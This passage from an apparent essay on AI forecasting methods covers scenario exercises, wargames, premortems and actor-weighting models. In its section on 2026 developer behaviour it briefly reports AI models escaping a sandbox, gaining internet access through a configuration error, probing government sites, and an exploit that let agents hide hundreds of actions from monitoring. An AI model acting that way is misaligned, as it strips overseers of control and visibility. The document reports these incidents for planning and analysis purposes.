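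AI agents may have a similar threshold. If an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it will finish a 50-step job about 8% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 200, it will finish about 78% of the time. A forecaster who tracked errors per step would see steady improvement, while one who counted the companies using agents might see no change for years and then a sudden rise.

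### Faster growth and breaks in behaviour

A trend can speed up enough to make forecasts badly wrong without any sudden jump. Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, and the best score on it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If a new record came every three months, each would add less than three months to the lead over the old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But a forecaster who kept extending the old trend would fall almost a year further behind every year. AI Impacts' method is unlikely to flag such a change, because its researchers generally reassess the trend with each new record. Forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament probably missed this kind of acceleration when they gave low odds to AI test scores that were later reached.

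Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. The Egyptian pyramids are one exception. They raised the record height of a building from 13 metres to 146.5 metres, mostly within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

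Neither measure works for a break in an actor's behavior. The US government had no yearly rate of export orders against chatbots, so the formula can't measure how large a break the June 2026 order was. A reader can only compare what an actor did with what it had said and done before, and decide whether the difference was large enough to upset a reasonable plan.

### Scenario studies that leave discontinuities out

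Many scenarios contain no surprises, although scenario writers often say that the method exists to deal with them. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on how well scenarios work, describes a comparison by Philip van Notten and colleagues of 22 scenario studies, eleven of which included a discontinuity. Seven of the eleven aimed to explore the future and four to support a decision. Ten came from an intuitive process, such as group discussion, and none of the studies built on computer models included a discontinuity.

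Half is a rough estimate. If the 22 studies were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The seven-to-four split is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 22 studies were of each kind. A study also counts if it included any discontinuity, even one unlike any that later happened, so the share that would have helped a planner must be smaller.

In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten (2005) concludes that scenario studies don't consider discontinuity "as a matter of course". He recommends that organisations build a "culture of curiosity" about the future before they commission a study. The European Environment Agency cites a 1999 American commission that examined 20 national security studies, all of which tended to extrapolate the concerns of their day.

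The large environmental studies have the same problem, according to *Global Discontinuity* (2023). It defines a discontinuity as a lasting shift in the structure of societies and ecosystems, which excludes shocks that soon pass. (AI Impacts counts the *Great Eastern*, although decades went by before anyone built a larger ship.) The paper gives four reasons why scenario writers prefer continuity:

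- Many believe that change is gradual, or that surprises average out over time.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate.
- Governments take part in many of the studies, and officials from different countries have to agree on the result.
- The standard models use equations fitted to the past, which can't produce a break.

These explanations come from the authors' experience, not from a count. They build on an earlier essay, *Excluded futures* (2020), which called the habit "continuity bias", so the two sources aren't independent. The 2023 paper does cite some documents, such as a report on emissions scenarios by the UN's climate panel that explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios.

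The complaint applies only partly to AI scenarios. AI 2027, the Centre for Future Generations' set and the Canadian workshop all include superintelligence, which would be a very sharp technical break. They are much more cautious about imagining change in governments and companies. In the British sets, the writers' own government takes no new action, which is an extreme case of the official influence that the 2023 paper describes.

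Consistency checks can have the same effect. The European Environment Agency cites Postma and Liebl's criticism that scenarios built on two axes tend to exclude surprising developments as inconsistent or logically impossible. The Centre for Future Generations' rule that no arms race starts before AI automates AI research is open to the same criticism. It excludes scenarios in which a government acts earlier than the writers consider sensible, although a break in behaviour often looks like this from outside.

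### ChatGPT and the speed of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising's designers drew up its technology tree in workshops in 2019 and February 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT or the explosion of interest in it, although their game did include a surge in the popularity of AI products in general.

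Whether this was a miss depends on what a player needed. The game would have helped an education ministry that used it to prepare for millions of people suddenly using AI products. It would not have helped a company predict which rival would release the product, or when. The game also doesn't seem to have led players to expect the political consequences so soon. In games before ChatGPT, early turns tended to be about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

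The facilitators were surprised despite their rehearsal. They write that they were unprepared at a gut level for so much progress to arrive in a product with little warning, but that they could reason their way to a new view and change their work accordingly. Playing the game may have helped them adapt, but this is their own account, and many people who had never played it changed their plans too.

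The designers did better on speed, partly by accident. They meant the tree to be a fairly accurate guide to the coming decades, but they set a faster pace than their median estimates, mainly for teaching, and that pace turned out to be closer to events.

AI 2027 set too fast a pace for 2025, when events moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed by the project's own first estimate. One exercise that ran too slow and one that ran too fast don't support a general correction in either direction. Running the same game at two speeds would be safer, and would show which of the players' plans depend on the pace.

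### Releases, incidents and a government order

AI companies connected their systems to the internet and sold access to them, although people who worried about advanced AI had spent years debating whether a very capable system could escape from an isolated computer. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post written after ChatGPT, a forecaster admits to having missed both this and the jump in public concern about AI. As far as the forecaster knows, nobody had described a future in which companies release increasingly capable systems for profit and are hard to slow down with safety tests.

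A commenter replied that two earlier texts had come close. A 2015 paper by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a 2018 chapter by Sotala both discussed the financial incentive to keep deploying more capable systems. The 2015 paper argued that isolating an AI would have limited use for this reason. Another reader had bought the book containing the 2018 chapter and read much of it without reaching that chapter. At least for that reader, the failure was one of attention to existing work, which better imagination wouldn't have fixed.

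The forecaster's diagnosis is more useful than the example. People predict one quantity well but forget how the world will respond to it, and so describe an inconsistent future. During the Covid pandemic, the forecaster overestimated the effect of lockdowns, because people also stayed home voluntarily when they heard that hospitals were full. A forecast in which AI reaches ChatGPT's level and nobody outside the field notices has the same fault. Another commenter calls this "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how strongly people react to dangers they can see.

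A weaker example is Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in 2025, which came after AI 2027 had predicted no more such extreme incidents that year. It is weaker because users helped provoke Grok and because the prediction left room for argument about what counts as extreme.

The clearest case from 2026 is the American government's turn, when the June order against Anthropic broke a pattern that Sarma and colleagues had described early that year. They observed that AI systems had passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and that "policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". This was a fair description of the past and wasn't offered as a forecast, but it was also the natural starting point for anyone planning the rest of 2026.

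Forecasters hadn't ruled out intervention: those on Metaculus had given a 10% chance of a formal veto before 2028. But the legal tool was hard to foresee. A better forecast of AI capabilities would not have been enough, because a planner could have known exactly how good the new models would be at finding software flaws and still have expected officials to respond as they had after every earlier milestone.

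### Hindsight and false alarms

The forecaster who missed the wide release of AI concedes that hindsight bias may explain the feeling that it was foreseeable. Finding an earlier text that describes an event doesn't settle whether the event was foreseeable, because people have written so much about the risks of AI that a reader who knows the outcome can find a passage to match almost anything. A fairer test is whether someone reading at the time would have had a reason to pick out that passage, such as a stated probability, a place in the summary, or a recommendation that depended on the event.

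The record includes false alarms as well as misses, but the false alarms attract less attention. AI 2027, for example, predicted a gain on a software repair test that was about five times the real one. Sarma and colleagues cite a study by Stuart Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues also note that Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. It is too early to call this revised warning false.

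Counting only misses can favor the wrong method. Suppose two teams get the same list of 40 possible breaks for the coming year, and two of them happen. The first team warns of four events and catches one. The second warns of 20 and catches both. The second team has no misses, but 20 events chosen at random would include both breaks 24% of the time, while four chosen at random would include at least one only 19% of the time. The first team's record is therefore slightly better evidence of skill, even though it missed an event.

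A planner might still prefer the second team's longer list. If preparing for an event costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 20, the total cost is 24 with the first team's warnings and 20 with the second's. If preparation costs 2 units, the totals are 28 and 40, and the shorter list is better. The right number of false alarms therefore depends on how much it costs to act on each warning. A government can afford to act on many warnings if each requires a phone number and a named official, but on very few if each requires a national computing reserve.

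### Surprises written into an exercise

Several techniques are meant to help scenarios and games handle discontinuities. There are reasons to expect them to work, but we have no measurements of the benefit for most of them. The European Environment Agency's review of 52 works found little compelling support for the large claims people make for scenario work in general. Only one of the works measured how organisations performed. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits, but this may be because well-run firms are more likely to plan.

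The simplest method is to write surprises into the exercise. Before a game, the organisers list unlikely events with large effects, which planners call wild cards. During the game, the facilitator introduces one as an inject, and the players have to respond. In a game about AI in hospitals, for example, the facilitator might announce halfway through that the American government has cut off foreign access to the model that most of the hospitals use. Scenario writers can do the same on paper by adding the event to each of their stories and rewriting what follows. The European Environment Agency's review suggests that this is easier when writers build scenarios up from individual trends, because they haven't already excluded unusual combinations by choosing a pair of axes.

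An inject tests how players respond to an event and can expose a weak plan, but it provides little evidence of whether they would have foreseen the event. Injects are also limited to events the organisers have thought of. Asking outsiders to write the cards would help somewhat, as would drawing them at random so that the facilitator doesn't always choose the most familiar ones.

An inject may also be too brief. In Intelligence Rising, for example, outside start-ups appear only as shocks, but a real start-up that surprised everyone would go on making decisions. If an inject introduces a new actor, somebody should play that actor for the rest of the game.

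### Starting from the outcome

George Wright and Paul Goodwin recommended in 2009 that planners begin with an extreme outcome and work backwards to its causes. The usual method projects present trends forward, so its scenarios tend to stay close to the present. A developer's planners might instead begin with "we can't serve any customers for two weeks". They would then list possible causes, such as a cyberattack, a court injunction, a quarrel with the cloud supplier or a government order, and look for an earlier step towards each one that they could watch for or prevent.

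The method's strength is that planners don't have to guess the cause. Few people would have thought of an export order that a company could obey only by cutting off every user, but planners who started from a two-week shutdown could have drafted customer messages and arranged a fallback without foreseeing that order. They would also have prepared for shutdowns that never came, so the case for the method depends on the fallback being cheap or useful for several causes.

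The Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional trees, which started from human extinction, is the closest thing to a test of working backwards from an outcome. Forecasters rated the resulting questions as far more informative than popular ones, but the first of the new questions won't resolve until 2030, so nobody knows yet whether the method identifies events that happen.

Extreme outcomes can also put people off. Research by Hodgkinson and Wright, cited in the European Environment Agency's review, suggests that managers may reject a scenario that describes a threat they can do nothing about. Starting with an outcome the organisation could survive, such as the two-week shutdown, is probably more productive than starting with one that destroys it.

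A premortem applies the same idea to a single plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as a way to get people to voice doubts about a project they have already agreed on. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, then the group pools them and changes the plan. Suppose a regulator is about to start licensing new AI models before public release. Told that it is 2029 and the scheme has collapsed, one official might write that developers kept their best models for internal use, which the scheme didn't cover, and another that a court struck the scheme down.

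This makes criticism easier, because a person who names a flaw is carrying out the task, not attacking a colleague's work. It may well produce a longer list of risks, but not necessarily a more accurate one, as the two teams with their 40 events show. The regulator could test the lists' accuracy by having half of its project teams run a premortem and the other half hold an ordinary review of the same length, then keeping the lists. After two years, it could check which lists contained more of the problems that arose, and how many of the listed problems never occurred.

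### Assumptions and early signs

In assumption-based planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army, planners list a plan's assumptions and mark those that could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime and would ruin it if they did. For each of these, they choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is weakening. They then decide how to try to keep the assumption true and what to do if it fails anyway.

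A British health service that relies on an American AI model to summarise patients' notes assumes that it will keep its access. This assumption is vital to its plan and has been plainly vulnerable since June 2026. A signpost might be a new American rule that treats access to a model as an export. The service could seek a written exemption for medical use to protect its access, and keep a weaker open-weight model running on its own computers as a hedge.

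The procedure works well for assumptions that people can state. The most harmful ones may seem too obvious to write down. Before 2026, "our American supplier will be allowed to serve us" might have been one of them. Someone from another organisation would catch some of these if they drew up the list, but an outsider from the same field may overlook the same assumptions. The people who write AI scenarios, for example, often advise one another.

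Horizon scanning is a search for signs that doesn't start from a plan. The Dutch public health institute RIVM quotes one definition that covers the systematic collection and use of information about events and trends, and another that stresses early signs of important developments. In practice, a small team reads a wide range of sources on a fixed schedule, records anything unusual, and decides which items to examine further. For AI policy, the sources might include draft rules, court filings, developers' safety reports and government contracts.

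A scan in the spring of 2026 could have picked up two signs that pointed in opposite directions: the Trump administration's revival of pre-release reviews and its pressure on states to weaken AI safety bills. Somebody still has to weigh the signs a scan finds, and a team that reports 50 a month may bury the one that matters, as happened to the reader who owned Sotala's chapter.

Scanning also favours striking items over slow ones. A discontinuity can come from several trends that look dull separately. Cheaper models, looser company rules on AI agents and a shortage of security staff might each deserve one line in a monthly report, yet together they could cause a sudden rise in successful attacks. A team can partly correct for this by asking every few months what would happen if three of its minor items continued at the same time.

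Because a scanning team's list is dated, it would be fairly easy to score. Each year, someone outside the team could count how many important events had appeared on the list beforehand and how many listed items came to nothing. Without this count, the team will tend to remember its successes more than its misses.

### Reassessment triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. For example, plans that assume advanced AI is far off would need revision if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. They also recommend that security measures respond to what a model can demonstrably do, even before its release, while policies on jobs can wait for observed effects such as layoffs.

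They then warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people dispute their meaning when it is time to apply them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They recommend instead that a trigger start a meeting to decide what to do. That is sensible, but it gives up part of the benefit, because the government can decide at the meeting that nothing has changed.

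Setting a trigger requires a forecast. Suppose a ministry wants to be ready when AI has automated half of AI research, and needs ten months to prepare. If the share is rising by 2 percentage points a month, the ministry has to start at 30%. If the share is doubling every five months, it has to start at 12.5%. If the ministry assumes steady growth but the share is doubling, it will start at 30% and have less than four months to prepare. So a trigger offers little protection against a change of slope unless the ministry sets it low and accepts some false alarms.

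Somebody also has to measure the share. Sarma and colleagues say the developers are best placed to do so, but each may be reluctant to publish figures its rivals can use. They expect outside estimates to be far less reliable.

Both of their examples concern what AI can do, but the break in June 2026 was a government's action. Triggers can also cover what actors do. A company that depends on an AI model might agree to review its plans whenever an agency gains a new role in the release of models or uses an existing power against one. The event has to be visible from outside, so the private request to pause that an official says the government had already made to Anthropic could not have served as a trigger. The executive order of early June was public, and a company that reviewed its plans the day it was issued would have had about a week to find another supplier.

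## The record on over-weighted and neglected actors, and methods against it

The designers of Intelligence Rising have made the clearest admission that an AI exercise had the wrong set of actors. They gave the corporate roles to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Looking back in 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that small start-ups were leading the development of the most innovative AI and making the best products. They mention Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI and the rise of companies promoting open-source models as changes that are hard to build into a game.

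Microsoft had a seat in the game mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the designers assumed that the partnership would last. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House agreement on safety controls. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft is not among them, and Anthropic and xAI didn't exist when the designers first chose the game's actors. A signature is only a rough sign of influence, but the list looks very different from the one in the game.

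New companies can also grow quickly relative to the game's two-year turns. Anthropic started in 2021 and was worth about $60 billion in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the equivalent of two turns, it would have gone from a plausible "shock" to a company that needed its own player.

D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, a role-play about AI for some 40 people, originally included the European Union, according to a game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley. The EU's players apparently found little to do. In the preview, only the American and Chinese governments remained. Three people played "the public". They spent two rounds complaining and then launched a coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the session ended.

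When a European team has little to do in a game, the reason may be the moves it was given more than Europe's lack of influence. A player who could keep a model off the European market, or block exports of Dutch chipmaking machines, would have had plenty to do. The same game designer, planning a new version, suspected that the chipmaker TSMC would be vital but dull to play, because it would only make chips, expand and hope that China didn't attack. Designers who want every player to enjoy the game will tend to leave such companies out, and the facilitator then has to remember what they can do.

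### AI 2027's single leader

In AI 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. One reader replied that no company was clearly ahead any more, because different companies led in different areas, and that the Project hadn't said which company it thought was leading.

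Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, why it has a single leading company. When the team started work in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, and they assumed by default that it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but adding a rival would have meant changes throughout the story, so they kept the single leader. Lifland thinks they could have foreseen the closer race. OpenAI had led mostly because it began using much more computing power before others did. If the team had guessed that computing power would spread across several companies, they should also have guessed that the lead would shrink.

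The smaller gap matters because it would change the scenario's central choice. In the slowdown ending, one committee decides that OpenBrain will give up a few months to make its AI safer. With its American rivals 3 to 9 months behind, OpenBrain has a good chance of doing this and staying ahead of them. With a lead of under two months, it would probably fall behind unless its rivals slowed down too, so the companies would have to negotiate. If three companies each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing to slow down, all three would agree only 34% of the time.

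Lifland also expects that companies in a close race would keep their best models to themselves for less time, so the public would have a better idea of what AI can do. He thinks the companies could check one another's power, unless the government chose a favourite and helped it defeat the rest.

In Astral Codex Ten's summary of AI 2027, the American government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what it can do in cyberwarfare. It then draws the companies into a relationship like that of defence contractors. The motive was a good guess, since worry about models that find software flaws prompted the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But the real government intervened more than half a year earlier than in the scenario, and it used export law instead of contracts.

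AI 2027 has the government intervene in "early 2027". If that means February, the scenario placed the intervention 22 months after publication, but the government acted after 14. AI progress over 2025 ran at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. A reader who corrected the scenario by delaying every event equally would have moved the government's intervention in the wrong direction.

The Chinese side is harder to judge. In the story, China starts nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, and its best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by one company, DeepCent. In November 2026, Moonshot, a real Chinese developer, was still planning its own releases and looking for its own computing power. So the merger, if one had begun, hadn't absorbed every leading developer, but the scenario doesn't require that by then. China's most important move in the story, the theft of OpenBrain's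 model, doesn't happen until 2027.

### What Kokotajlo expected in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) had already told a story of this kind, with an entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. The 2024 entry puts China and the United States in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, so Astral Codex Ten counts the prediction as about a year and a half late. The entries for 2022 and 2023 don't mention a chip battle, though on a more generous reading, one that was full-on in 2024 could have begun earlier.

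In both of Kokotajlo's stories, the American government used export controls or a similar power sooner than he expected. Two cases are too few to support a rule, especially when one person wrote or led both stories. But they are a reason to ask in the next exercise what would happen if the government acted a year earlier.

His list of companies with very large models in 2022 was OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. It left out Anthropic, then a few months old. The list was sensible for 2022, but it shows how soon a correct list of actors can go out of date in a five-year scenario.

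Kokotajlo's clearest error about how actors would behave concerns propaganda. He expected companies and political campaigns to use AI heavily to shape opinion, and the internet to split into territories with separate technology for left and right. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he explains that he was extending a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and to be influencing debate through their moderation decisions. Instead, the companies did less of this, and some switched to supporting Donald Trump. He is much less sure how much AI propaganda there is, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. The evidence is therefore stronger that he misjudged the companies' politics than that he overestimated the propaganda.

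Kokotajlo also expected companies to sell AI companions that play video games with their users. Companies could probably have built them, but processing a game's images is very expensive and the extra revenue would be small. Kokotajlo says he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. The failure of this prediction didn't depend on anyone's motives changing, so a writer could have caught the error in 2021 by asking what a company would gain.

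### How developers and officials behaved in 2026

Some players of Intelligence Rising agreed to pause AI development early, which the facilitators called "perhaps less realistic". OpenAI then paused twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

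OpenAI's September training pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

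These decisions count against any scenario in which a leading developer stops only when forced to. They are weaker evidence that developers will make large sacrifices for safety. Eleven days is about a fifth of a two-month lead, and much shorter than the slowdown in AI 2027. OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides caution. It was reviewing its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so another escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation.

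The government's behaviour was less consistent. In Intelligence Rising, partnerships between the American government and AI companies often left the final decision on deployment to the companies. American players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this to the wealth and influence companies acquire late in the game. In June 2026, by contrast, officials forced a company to withdraw its newest models three days after their release.

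The September accord looks more like the games. It is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency, and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with his June order on pre-release scrutiny and says the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction". A game that gave the American government one fixed attitude throughout 2026 would have been wrong about either the June order or the September accord.

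The accord also casts some doubt on an assumption about audits, which players of Intelligence Rising rarely made a priority. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee review by January 31. So far these are promises. Evidence about behaviour will come when an auditor finds a serious problem and a company has to choose between fixing it and keeping to its launch date.

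Some actors that mattered in 2026 weren't rivals in the race. A finding by Amazon's researchers set off the dispute between the government and Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Intelligence Rising's usual cast included neither kind of actor. They influenced events through what they discovered, so a designer who lists only actors with money, troops or computing power will probably overlook them.

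### Pausing training and delaying a final deployment

OpenAI's pauses resemble the ones that players in some games of Intelligence Rising agreed to earlier in play, so they don't contradict the finding that no team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns. A company that stops training for 11 days can start again with most of its position intact, whereas a team that waits on the last turn of the game may lose everything to a rival.

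Suppose a company values being first at 100 and counts a disaster as a loss of 200. A pause that reduces the risk of disaster by two percentage points is then worth 4 to it. During ordinary training, pausing carries a 1% chance of losing first place, an expected loss of 1, so the company pauses. Just before the final deployment, with a rival equally close, the chance is 50% and the expected loss is 50, so the company goes ahead, even though it is just as concerned about safety as before.

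OpenAI also had more warning than the players. It saw its models get around their restrictions during development, while the game rolls dice for safety only after deployment. If the game had safety rolls during research, the same players might pause early more often.

There would be evidence against the games' finding only if a company held back a finished system for safety reasons, even though it expected the system to be decisive and a rival was close behind.

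### Bueno de Mesquita's weights

Most games and stories don't specify how much weight each actor has. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita calculates this weight. He asks experts to list everyone with a stake in a policy question and to estimate three things for each: the outcome the actor wants, on a scale from 0 to 100; its capability (how much influence it could use); and its salience (how much it cares about this question compared with its other concerns). MACTOR also scores influence, but Bueno de Mesquita multiplies capability by salience, which reduces the weight of a powerful actor that is busy with something else.

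The simplest forecast is a mean of the positions $x_i$, weighted by capability $c_i$ times salience $s_i$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i s_i}$$

Suppose the question is how strict a new AI law will be, on a scale from 0 (no new duties) to 100 (a licence required for every model). The figures are invented.

| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
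| Developers | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Legislature | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Regulator | 80 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The forecast is

$$\frac{0.81 \times 20 + 0.28 \times 60 + 0.54 \times 80}{0.81 + 0.28 + 0.54} = \frac{76.2}{1.63} \approx 47$$

Suppose the analyst has over-weighted the regulator, which is occupied with another crisis and has a salience of only 0.3. Correcting this lowers the regulator's weight to 0.18 and the forecast from 47 to 37. Leaving the regulator out would give 30. Conversely, an incident that made the distracted regulator pay attention would raise the forecast from 37 to 47, even though nobody had gained power or changed their mind.

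The effect of a small error in a weight depends on how far the actor's position is from the forecast:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{x_i - \hat{x}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_i = c_i s_i$. The regulator is 33 points from the original forecast and the legislature is 13, so a small error in the regulator's weight shifts the forecast about two and a half times as much as an equal error in the legislature's. An analyst with little time should therefore first check the weights of the actors whose positions are farthest from the forecast.

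Many versions of the method use the weighted median, the position at which half the total weight lies on each side, and this can jump after a small change in weights. In the table, the developers hold just under half the weight, so the median is the legislature's position, 60. When the regulator's weight falls to 0.18, the developers hold 64% of the total and the median drops to 20. A cut from 0.54 to 0.52 would have been enough to cause that drop, and no expert can estimate influence that precisely.

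Bueno de Mesquita's full model adds bargaining. Each actor estimates what it would gain by challenging each of the others, given who would support either side. It then makes demands on those it thinks it can move. Actors who receive demands may shift position, and the program repeats the process until further rounds change little. In 1984 he published a forecast based on this approach that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would come to lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did in 1989.

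His supporters often cite an accuracy of about 90%. The figure comes partly from Stanley Feder, who used the model at the Central Intelligence Agency and described the results in the agency's journal. But Feder also reported that ordinary analysts were right about 90% of the time. The model was more precise than the analysts, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often.

Critics object that much of the record comes from work for governments and companies, so outsiders can't count the misses. Published descriptions of the model also left enough unclear that Scholz, Calbert and Smith wrote a 2011 paper, *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, to work out how it operates. The political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett defended the approach in 1996 by pointing to forecasts published before the events.

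In a more independent test, Thomson, Stokman and colleagues compared several models on the same European Union legislative disputes (*The European Union Decides*, 2006). A simple compromise model, close to the weighted mean above, did at least as well as a more elaborate one based on Bueno de Mesquita's challenges. The experts' estimates of positions and weights may therefore provide most of the useful information, and the simulated bargaining may add little.

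EU laws usually end in a compromise, so a mean is a suitable forecast for them. The June 2026 order did not end in a compromise, and officials could either block the models or leave them available. A mean forecast of 47 would have been of very little use to Anthropic's customers.

An analyst can use the numbers to look for an over-weighted actor afterwards. If the law in the example came out at a strictness of 37, a regulator weight of 0.18 would explain it, but so would developers who secretly wanted 1 instead of 20. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right from one outcome, and would need several decisions involving the same actors, or documents that show what the developers asked for in private.

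### Letting new actors in

Players of Intelligence Rising could already create new organisations through their free-form actions, if the facilitator allowed it. This helps only when a player wants the new organisation to exist. The players who control Alphabet have no reason to invent a start-up that would overtake them, so the facilitator has to introduce it.

An organiser could keep one or two people in reserve and decide in advance when they join. Lifland's hindsight suggests a rule based on how computing power is divided among companies. If $q_i$ is company $i$'s share, economists' usual measure of the effective number of companies is $1/\sum q_i^2$. Shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give 2.4, and shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% give 3.8. The organiser would seat two companies in the first case and four in the second, and recalculate after each turn.

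Under this rule, AI 2027 would have had warning of a close race, provided it had forecast the shares correctly. The rule would miss a company that gets excellent results from little computing power, or one like Amazon in June 2026 that mattered because of what its researchers found. More seats also slow a game down, because the number of pairs that can negotiate privately rises from 6 with four teams to 15 with six.

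No published comparison tests whether games with rules for new entrants do better. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising showed that changing the rules is practical when they added a new way of representing computing power at a participant's request. An easier first step would be to ask before each game what every absent actor could stop or reveal, a question that would have had good answers for both the EU and Amazon.

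### Casting people who know the actor

Giving a role to someone who knows the real actor should reduce errors about what that actor wants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with a technical background often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets, so the same role may lead to different decisions depending on who plays it. But players can be confident in a role and still play it inaccurately, and careful casting made no difference in the few groups where Green tried it.

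Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who had followed the Trump administration closely in 2025 would have had good reason to play it as an opponent of pre-release reviews, but events in the spring of 2026 would have proved them wrong. Insiders also have their own interests, so an executive who plays their own company in front of competitors and officials will be tempted to make it look responsible. Executives might be more useful playing a rival, because they spend much of their time at work guessing what rivals will do.

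Before the game, organisers could ask each candidate for a role to forecast several real decisions that the actor has to make in the next few months. This would test candidates' knowledge separately from their confidence. If former officials forecast a ministry's decisions no better than a well-read student, they add less to the game than they seem to.

### One scenario with different governments

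The AI Futures Project has varied the governments in its tabletop exercises, which helps to show how much the outcome depends on each one. In a version similar to Plan A, the American leadership was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real leadership to be. That leadership led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

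In "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the worried and competent one, and it refused to accept American dominance. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to. This time the AIs won easily. A person who played both games attributes the difference to what each country could do without a deal. The United States could fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk, so China was happy to take almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that didn't care about the danger. It had much less computing power, and even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support its proposal.

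This directly tests whether an actor is over-weighted. If changing China's attitude makes little difference and changing America's decides the outcome, a designer should spend more effort on getting the American role right. It also supports the criticism that Plan A depends heavily on an unusual American government.

But two sessions can't establish that much. The player who represents the AIs draws their goals at random, so the AIs may have been more dangerous in one game than in the other. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese players could have been bolder, and they had little time because the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence. A fairer comparison would keep the AIs' goals the same and run each version several times. For example, three groups might play each version, with the humans winning all three games with a careful America and losing all three with a careful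 China. If it made no difference which government was careful, three wins in six games would fall that way one time in 20. Adding games in which both governments were careful, or neither was, would show whether China's attitude matters more once America is willing to pause.

The result would still depend on the rules. If a facilitator gave China a larger share of the world's chips, or started the story three years earlier, China's attitude might matter a great deal.

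### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (October 2025), proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw, but passing this test isn't enough to make a policy good.

The question "Is the world in equilibrium?" is the part of the method most relevant to misjudged actors. At each point in the story, the writer asks whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country signs a treaty and then doesn't try to escape it, the writer has to explain why. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that real actors sometimes act against their own interests, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate, but they want the story to give the reason.

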